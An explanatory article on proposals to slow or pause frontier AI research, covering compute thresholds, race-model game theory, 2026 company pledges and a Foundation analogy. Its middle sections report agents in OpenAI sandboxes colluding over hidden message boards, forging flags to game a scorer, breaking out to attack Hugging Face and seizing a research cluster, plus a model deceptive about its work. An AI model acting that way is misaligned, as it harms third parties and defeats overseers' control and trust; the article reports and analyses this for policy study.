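# Proposals for an authority to slow or pause advanced AI research, and their history in fiction and policy

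## What would it mean to put AI research under an authority?

An authority over AI research would be a national or international body with the power to limit the building of the most capable AI models, not only advise on it. Researchers and campaigners have called for slowing or pausing that work since 2023, and in 2026 the call spread into the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary.

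The proposals concern frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the capabilities and risks of such models, defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Spam filters and route planners are not part of this discussion.

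### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, and an automated procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights little by little until the model's predictions improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and stress that engineers cannot tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice. To fix a bad tendency, developers have to train the model again and test whether the tendency has gone, because they cannot find and correct a faulty line of code as they could in an ordinary program.

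After the main training run, developers train the model further by showing it examples of good answers or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but they cannot do that for a model that does not exist yet, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes institutions partly modelled on nuclear ones, adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does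 so once or twice a year, so a rule tied to compute would not affect anyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known compute thresholds above which extra rules apply: 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, and 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act.

Compute is a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges while arguing for thresholds. Training runs are also growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months, and at that rate it increases tenfold in about 20 months. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none imposes any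 duties related to inference, although a developer can get more out of a smaller model by letting it run longer on each task.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in ways that would matter in a statute. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill Axios describes in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, speaks of a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". That wording might leave out a very capable system that stayed under control.

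Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into its systems. Scientific American quoted the company as saying, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." But three months later, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the process was starting to happen across the industry. The share of code written by Claude is a loose measure of recursive self-improvement, since a model can write most of a program while people still decide what to try next.

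### Degrees of restraint

Advocates of restraint ask for quite different things. From the mildest to the most severe:

- Voluntary delay: a company holds back its own work and resumes when it chooses.
- Mandatory testing: the law obliges a company to check its models for dangerous abilities.
- Licensing: a company needs permission before it starts a large training run.
- Pacing: companies slow the growth of capability so that safety work keeps up, without stopping.
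- Pause: companies stop training more capable models for a time. A "moratorium" is the same thing when a law or an agreement imposes it.
- Permanent ban: nobody may ever build a given kind of AI.

The steps overlap. Testing has little effect unless a bad result has consequences, and *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for frontier developers, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under Amodei's version of pacing, training would continue, but companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would confirm that they had. Sanders wants to combine two of the steps, an immediate pause on advanced development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades and would end once developers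 can build superintelligence safely. Such a long pause differs from a ban because it has an exit condition, a test stated in advance that must be met before the restraint lifts.

The word "authority" can also refer to three kinds of body. One kind only advises, like the more than 100 independent experts, with nominees from over 30 countries, who guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. A second kind issues licenses. It decides on applications one at a time and can refuse a company that fails its conditions, but a company that meets them may go ahead. A third kind can order a halt without waiting for an application, and its order binds even companies that have broken no rule.

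Many designs require a licence for training runs above one level of compute and prohibit runs above a higher level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared the thresholds for licensing or monitoring and for prohibition in eight proposals for international agreements. Four proposals gave figures, and the level at which they prohibit training varies a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy. The lowest limit would therefore forbid new runs far smaller than ones already completed, while the highest would have allowed somewhat larger ones.

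### The argument for an authority

Advocates differ over how much power the body needs, but their reasoning has a common skeleton:

1. The capability of AI models is growing faster than the work of making them safe.
2. Some failures of very capable models would be irreversible.
3. No company or country can slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it.
4. So someone must have the power to bind them all.

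Scher and colleagues, discussing the race between capability and safety, point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still word requests so that a model breaks its developer's rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Sceptics deny that such lapses point to a coming catastrophe. According to an unsigned summary of their view in Improve the News, real systems have already disproven the premises, though the summary offers no evidence. Its other objection is that defences against misuse need hands-on experience, which a pause would cut off. This objection has had serious supporters, including Amodei, who thinks the pause proposals of 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting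 on bacteria. He thinks the objection no longer applies, since current models misbehave in ways worth studying.

This case differs from the ordinary one for product regulation because the harm could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues grant that humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, cyberattacks and even AI-assisted weapons. They fear systems capable enough to disempower people permanently, leaving no chance to try again. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These answers are opinions, and the respondents had no earlier cases to reason from. Axios reports in its piece on the Sanders bill that other critics regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the industry and want attention on harms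 at a human scale.

The claim that nobody can slow down alone comes from the AI companies' own staff. Their letter, most of which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. But at least one company has slowed some of its work alone. After an accident in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This shows that a company can withstand a delay of weeks, though not necessarily one of years.

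The conclusion draws the widest disagreement, partly because the premises support it only if such a body could do the job and would do less harm than the race it stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis that endorses Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI and describes "extraordinary barriers" to controlling it. State legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws accept that only coordinated pacing is likely to prevent a catastrophe, but in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they call on the companies themselves to coordinate. Others would strengthen defences first, or merge the competing efforts into a single international project. Some want the United States to race ahead while holding its rivals back; Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the fear among American companies and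 policymakers that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Advocates of restraint now usually cite the accident behind OpenAI's delay. OpenAI tests how well its models can hack inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to have no open connection to the internet. By OpenAI's account, agents could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which could reach the internet. On May 12, 2026, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents turned the service into a message board and found a way to make it send internet requests on their behalf. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage that the agents caused on July 4 did not grasp its significance. Engineers rebuilt the service,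 which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed.

One of those tests, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main source for what the agents did next. It was written by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task started a new message board by hiding messages in directory names. Within days, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

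Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they began a joint effort to learn how the scorer worked and deceive it. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for what they called the "collective". About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and stopped, but it went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused and left the board. The scorer did not check how the flags had been obtained, and the attack did not improve anyone's score.

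The damage was modest for such a deep intrusion. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster before an alert exposed them on July 19. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

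So the incident is considered important because of what people infer from it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more powerful swarm with a similar disposition could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that she was not sure another warning would come before it was too late. These forecasts come from well-placed people, but the incident supports them only in part. It is good evidence that agents can cooperate on an attack nobody ordered, and much weaker evidence of how soon such a group could do far greater damage.

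The incident could also support measures short of a halt. The monitoring that OpenAI ran on many of its other training runs was switched off for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both figures come from tests run after the incident, and the first may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. Even so, a rule requiring companies to monitor internal tests might have been enough. A rule that applied only on release would not have covered the case, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A training-compute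 threshold might have covered that model, but it would not have addressed the very long reasoning at inference that OpenAI names as a main driver of the attack.

No outside body had the power to find any of this out. OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, limited them to events up to July 13 and gave them six days on its premises. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports a bill to create a way to shut down dangerous models, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that he believed the episode was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents only if they wish to.

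## Why would laboratories not slow down on their own?

A company that slows down may lose customers and researchers to a faster rival, and it gives up revenue that its investors were counting on. It bears these losses alone, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower chance of disaster. That benefit is smaller if the competitors carry on, because a disaster that one laboratory avoids can still happen at another. This argument from competition does not depend on anyone being greedy or reckless. An executive who fears the technology may conclude that stopping would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

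After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened the security of its research environments, which caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might slow down, perhaps together with others, but that some laboratories might refuse.

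People who distrust the companies accept much of this argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument into mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

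A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

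Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an expected value of *s*, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The cut therefore gains it ε*se*/μ.
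- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

The team stops cutting safety when a further cut would lose it as much as it gains. This happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. Danger rises with the number of teams, *n*, because a team with many rivals will probably lose and so has little reason to make its own victory safe.

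Knowledge changes the result. If teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut precautions to make up for it. If they know everyone's, the leader always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
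| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would reduce the 60% to 20%, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. However, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters greatly, because only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

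OpenAI has begun to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a step towards shared safety standards. In the race model, such news can make a race more dangerous by showing rivals how close they are. The race model does not cover news about rivals' precautions, because it assumes that teams can neither observe each other's safety levels nor make binding promises about them. It also assumes that one winner takes everything and that precautions never help a team commercially. Its percentages therefore illustrate how competition can increase danger and are not forecasts.

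### What would change a laboratory's choice

A simpler game shows what an authority could add. Two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below represent how good each laboratory expects the outcome to be for itself, after allowing for the risk of disaster, with A's number first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
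| **A races** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If laboratory B slows, laboratory A gets 6 by slowing and 9 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore end up with 3 each, although they would have had 6 each if both had slowed. Verification would not help, because a laboratory that knew its rival had slowed would still get 9 by racing and only 6 by slowing.

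An authority could fine any laboratory that races. A fine of 1 changes nothing. A fine of 2.5 discourages A from racing against a rival that races (0.5 for racing, 1 for slowing) but not against one that slows (6.5 for racing, 6 for slowing), so one laboratory is likely to race while the other holds back. Only a fine above 3 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authority detects only half of offenders, the fine must exceed 6, and if it detects one in ten, the fine must exceed 30, more than three times the most a laboratory could win. Fines of that size may be impossible to collect, so an authority with poor detection would have to prevent forbidden training instead of punishing it afterwards.

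The game is different if only one payoff changes, so that racing alone is worth just 5. This could happen if the laboratories think racing alone is more dangerous or expect to gain less from being first.

| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A still races if it expects B to race, but it prefers to slow if B slows. With these numbers, A will slow if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Verification may be enough here, since each laboratory lacks only confidence that the other will slow.

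A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, also models a two-player race, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* In "Trust", one of its four possible outcomes, both players would rather pause but fear being exploited, as in the assurance game. In "Preemption", both race. The outcome depends partly on the size of the winner's advantage. The bigger the advantage, the less room there is for an agreement that both sides would rationally keep. So people may disagree about the need for penalties because they disagree about how much the winner stands to gain.

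OpenAI describes its position as something like the assurance game. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. This complaint is only weak evidence that OpenAI is in an assurance game, because a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down and might make the same complaint. Even if most laboratories would slow down when others did, a single one that prefers to race could spoil an arrangement based on trust. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei making this point. He says regulation is the most effective way to pace the industry because it also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily.

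### What the companies did in 2026

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, can be read as an attempt to supply the missing confidence first and the rules later. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a permanent place inside it. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff are the precedent.
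2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, including a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the proposal, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

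OpenAI's September pause followed another lapse, in which an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. On September 28, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for reporting its work to users (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that it was more capable than earlier models at long tasks but more deceptive about what it had done. OpenAI abandoned the release and turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable still. The company withheld a product without committing to develop more capable models more slowly.

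Anthropic went further at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation and announced measures that the company would take alone. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its stated aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though research on safety and security is exempt. The company intends this wait as a first, small speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

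### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, the US government backed an agreement of its own. On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

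1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

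The accord covers training as well as release, so its controls would apply to research models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. But it creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not name a common auditor or require a single testing method. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as accepting that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

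None of the four layers limits how fast a company may increase its models' capability, so in the prisoner's dilemma above, the accord amounts to a fine of zero. It could do more in an assurance game, where audits might convince each company that the others were being careful. But each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals gain confidence only if the company shares the findings. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they could share findings at those meetings.

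### Does restraint spread?

Amodei bases his case for acting alone on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. There is some evidence for his view. OpenAI matched the commitment to embedded evaluators within days, and the accord, with its external auditors, followed about two weeks later.

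The practice has weakened somewhat as it has spread. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators may also lack independence. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a client. Amodei admits that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence.

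Others find the delays too small to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI past the point where Anthropic could stop it. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that moment by 84 days. He likens the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop the car. The calculation leaves out the delay in pretraining, and six generations is a guess. But Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and a six-week delay with a 14-day wait after each new model is far shorter than that. Amodei does want the law to make all companies wait 60 to 90 days, but Häggström objects on moral grounds that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its rivals do.

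Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins, and that the company decides where safety research ends and capability research starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before its shares began trading in November. Tech Trenches believes that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on November 9, and that its shares rose about 7% on the day the news appeared. The shares were joining major indexes that day, so the news may have had little to do with the rise.

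These events fit the race model better than either side's account might suggest. In that model, when everyone can see who is ahead, the leader slows down for safety only as much as its lead allows. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of the other companies in 2026, and they accepted delays of weeks or a few months. Amodei has said that holding back an earlier AI model, Mythos, from February to June probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. If this pattern holds, companies will voluntarily delay less whenever the race gets closer, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the most danger.

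However, the model leaves out the profit that precautions can bring. A customer has little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Such reasons are much weaker for a research model that no customer will ever use.

### The "normal technology" objection

The race may matter less than these arguments imply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations learn to use it. On this view, a more capable model has little effect until hospitals, banks and armies adapt to it, and the winner of the race gains a temporary lead in a market. They think governments can deal with unsafe uses sector by sector, as they do with other technologies.

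For catastrophic risks, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to restrict who can develop AI. Much of the protection it proposes lies outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages. The paper argues that restrictions are hard to enforce as the cost of training falls, and that they concentrate AI in a few organisations whose failure would affect everyone. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic restrictions would do harm without any benefit.

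The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support, because better monitoring might have caught the attack early, and monitoring is a resilience measure that does not require anyone to stop training.

Advocates of pacing reply that slow adoption does not slow what happens inside a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came mainly from a model that was never on the market, and AI that speeds up AI research needs no outside customers. Resilience also assumes that people can still recover, which those who fear a permanent loss of control doubt. Defences take time to build, and pacing is meant to provide that time, so advocates see pacing and resilience as complementary.

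The two camps disagree mainly about speed. If AI capability turns into power over the outside world only as fast as institutions adapt, people will have time to learn from failures and repair the damage. In 2026, agents reached another company's servers without needing anyone to adopt them, which counts against relying on that delay. But the damage was modest and people repaired it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Nobody has yet had to recover from a larger attack, so the incident doesn't show how well resilience would work against one.

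## What does Asimov's Foundation say about controlling technology?

Isaac Asimov's *The Foundation Trilogy* describes a plan for recovering from a collapse that nobody could prevent. Asimov began the first story in August 1941 and took the idea from Edward Gibbon's history of the fall of Rome. The stories appeared in the magazine Astounding between 1942 and 1950, and as three books from 1951 to 1953. The Foundation resembles an authority over technology in that it can switch off its neighbours' machines, but it does not try to stop research. In other stories, Asimov wrote about people who do try to stop research, and they mostly fail.

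### The Seldon Plan

The stories open in a Galactic Empire that has lasted 12,000 years. The mathematician Hari Seldon has developed psychohistory, an imaginary science that predicts how very large populations will behave. He calculates a 92.5% chance that the capital planet, Trantor, will be in ruins within three centuries.

One character compares psychohistory to the theory of gases, which predicts what a gas will do although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Statistics offers some support for the comparison. If each person in a group of 100 chooses between two options independently, as if by tossing a coin, the share choosing the first option typically differs from half by about 5 percentage points. In a group of a million, it differs by about 0.05 percentage points. Asimov gives no equations, but he gives psychohistory two limits that fit this reasoning. It cannot predict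 what one individual will do over any length of time, and it works only on people who do not know the predictions. People who knew them might all react to the same news, and their choices would no longer be independent.

The aristocrats who rule in the emperor's name put Seldon on trial. He tells them that the Empire is past saving because a society has inertia. Changing its course takes either a number of people comparable to its population or a very long time, and his project has fewer than 100,000 people, families included. But a small push now could shorten the coming dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000. His stated method is to compile an encyclopedia of all human knowledge, so that later generations will not have to rediscover it. The court exiles the project to Terminus, a planet at the edge of the galaxy with almost no metals. Seldon wanted this exile and had been preparing for the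 move for two and a half years.

In a recording played fifty years later, Seldon tells the scholars that the encyclopedia was a pretext for settling a community of scientists among worlds that were losing their technology. Events will push this community towards founding a second empire. At intervals the community faces a "Seldon Crisis", in which its leaders have only one workable course left. Seldon sent no trained psychologists or textbooks on psychohistory to Terminus, so that nobody there could work out the plan and upset it.

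Hari Seldon also set up a Second Foundation, a hidden group of psychohistorians with mental powers, who watch over his plan and correct it. Reger's *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* recounts that Asimov's editor, John Campbell, pressed him to explore how psychohistory might fail. Asimov responded with the Mule, a mutant who can change other people's emotions and who conquers the first Foundation. Psychohistory can't account for him because it depends on millions of people making separate decisions, and he can make them all feel the same thing.

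The Second Foundation defeats the Mule, but doing so reveals it to the people it has been steering. Some of these people resent having secret guardians and set out to destroy them. The guardians survive by sacrificing fifty of their own, which convinces the first Foundation that it has found them all. The trilogy ends with the guardians still in control, and nobody outside the group knows they survived.

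### "Bridle and Saddle"

"Bridle and Saddle" (1942), which Asimov retitled "The Mayors" for the book, is the story that deals most directly with controlling technology. Thirty years before the story begins, Terminus was an almost undefended planet that understood nuclear power, surrounded by four kingdoms that had lost it. Anacreon, the strongest of them, set up a military base there. Salvor Hardin, the mayor, visited the other three and pointed out what would happen to them if Anacreon alone obtained nuclear power. They sent Anacreon a joint ultimatum, and it withdrew.

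Hardin then gave nuclear technology to all four kingdoms, in a form that he could control:

1. The Foundation rebuilds the kingdoms' power plants, opens clinics and services their warships.
2. It trains young people from the kingdoms as priests to operate the equipment. They learn which actions produce which results but not the reasons, and they sincerely believe in the religion that surrounds the work.
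3. The ablest students stay on Terminus as researchers, so the kingdoms lose the people most likely to work out the theory for themselves.
4. The kings go along with this because the religion makes them divine. On ceremonial occasions the king of Anacreon has a glowing aura and a flying throne, both supplied by the Foundation.

The priests know a radioactive treatment for cancer only as Holy Food. When someone tampers with a temple's power plant and contaminates a city, even the priests see the contamination as divine vengeance.

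Hardin's opponents at home accuse him of arming the enemy. Their leader, Sef Sermak, asks what would stop a clever priest from seeing through the ritual, learning the real techniques and selling them. Hardin replies that this would take lifetimes of training and an excellent brain.

A merchant ship from Anacreon then finds a derelict Imperial battle cruiser, two miles long, and the kingdom's regent, Wienis, demands that the Foundation repair it. He plans to use it against Terminus. Hardin agrees, but his engineers add a hyperwave relay, which Wienis has never heard of and which lets someone far away cut the ship's power. On the night of the attack, the ship's priest pronounces a curse over the communications system, and at midnight someone in a temple light-years away triggers the relay. The engines, guns and lights fail, and the frightened crew seizes its admiral and forces him to call off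 the fleet. At the same moment every priest on Anacreon goes on strike, and power, water, heating and communications stop everywhere outside the temples. Wienis tries to shoot Hardin, who is wearing a force field, and then kills himself.

Hardin explains the situation with a fable. A horse that feared a wolf let a man saddle it so they could hunt the wolf together. When the wolf was dead, the man refused to take off the saddle. Similarly, the kings accepted the religion to secure their own thrones, and it gave control of their power supply to priests who take orders from Terminus.

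Asimov shows that this control harms people. The strike cuts off heat on the wintry half of a planet and closes hospitals to new patients, although the people it hurts had no part in planning the attack. Withholding the knowledge also helped cause the war. Wienis persuades the young king to attack by telling him, largely correctly, that the Foundation gives them only scraps and keeps the rest so that it can one day rule the galaxy. After the victory, Seldon warns in another recording that the priests' influence can defend the Foundation but cannot conquer anyone, because nationalism will grow to oppose it. In a later story, the Foundation gives up religion and relies on trade.

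### What the Foundation holds back

Asimov's Foundation controls who has access to knowledge rather than slowing science. It lets others use its machines but keeps the designs to itself, and its own research continues.

Asimov presents the loss of curiosity as a cause of the Empire's decline. Hardin complains that the encyclopedia's editors are content to classify earlier scientists' work when they should be improving on it. An Imperial chancellor later mentions that a nuclear power plant has melted down, probably because of poor repairs. Good technicians are now hard to find, so the government is considering severe restrictions on nuclear power. The proposed restrictions are a symptom of the Empire's decline, because officials want to limit a technology they no longer know how to maintain.

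In "The Traders" (1944), the planet Askone bans nuclear devices outright on religious grounds and sentences a Foundation agent to death for trying to sell them. The trader Limmar Ponyets sells an ambitious councillor a machine that turns iron into gold, secretly records him using it, and blackmails him into freeing the agent and opening the market. The Foundation wants to break the ban because it has no hold over a planet that uses none of its machines.

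The one exception is psychohistory, a whole science that Seldon withheld from Terminus and that the Second Foundation keeps secret for centuries. He did this to protect the plan, and psychohistory is not dangerous in the way a weapon is.

AI companies already practise a mild form of Hardin's method when they let customers use a model over the internet but keep the weights to themselves. An authority might do the same on a larger scale by deciding who can use the best models or chips. But Hardin's method depends on a gap in understanding that his neighbours could not close in a lifetime, and Scher and colleagues estimate that American companies are only around six months ahead of their nearest Chinese competitor. Anacreon had nobody who could recognise the relay in the repaired cruiser, whereas a modern government that bought foreign chips would have engineers able to look for a hidden switch.

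### Asimov's other guardians

Asimov had already imagined an authority over research in "Trends" (1939). A Moon rocket explodes on take-off, and a religious movement turns the public against science. Congress creates a federal bureau that requires every laboratory to submit its plans in advance and can ban any project. The rocket's inventor secretly builds a second one and flies round the Moon, and by the time he returns, the public is turning back toward science. The bureau is a product of a passing panic and loses its support when the panic ends.

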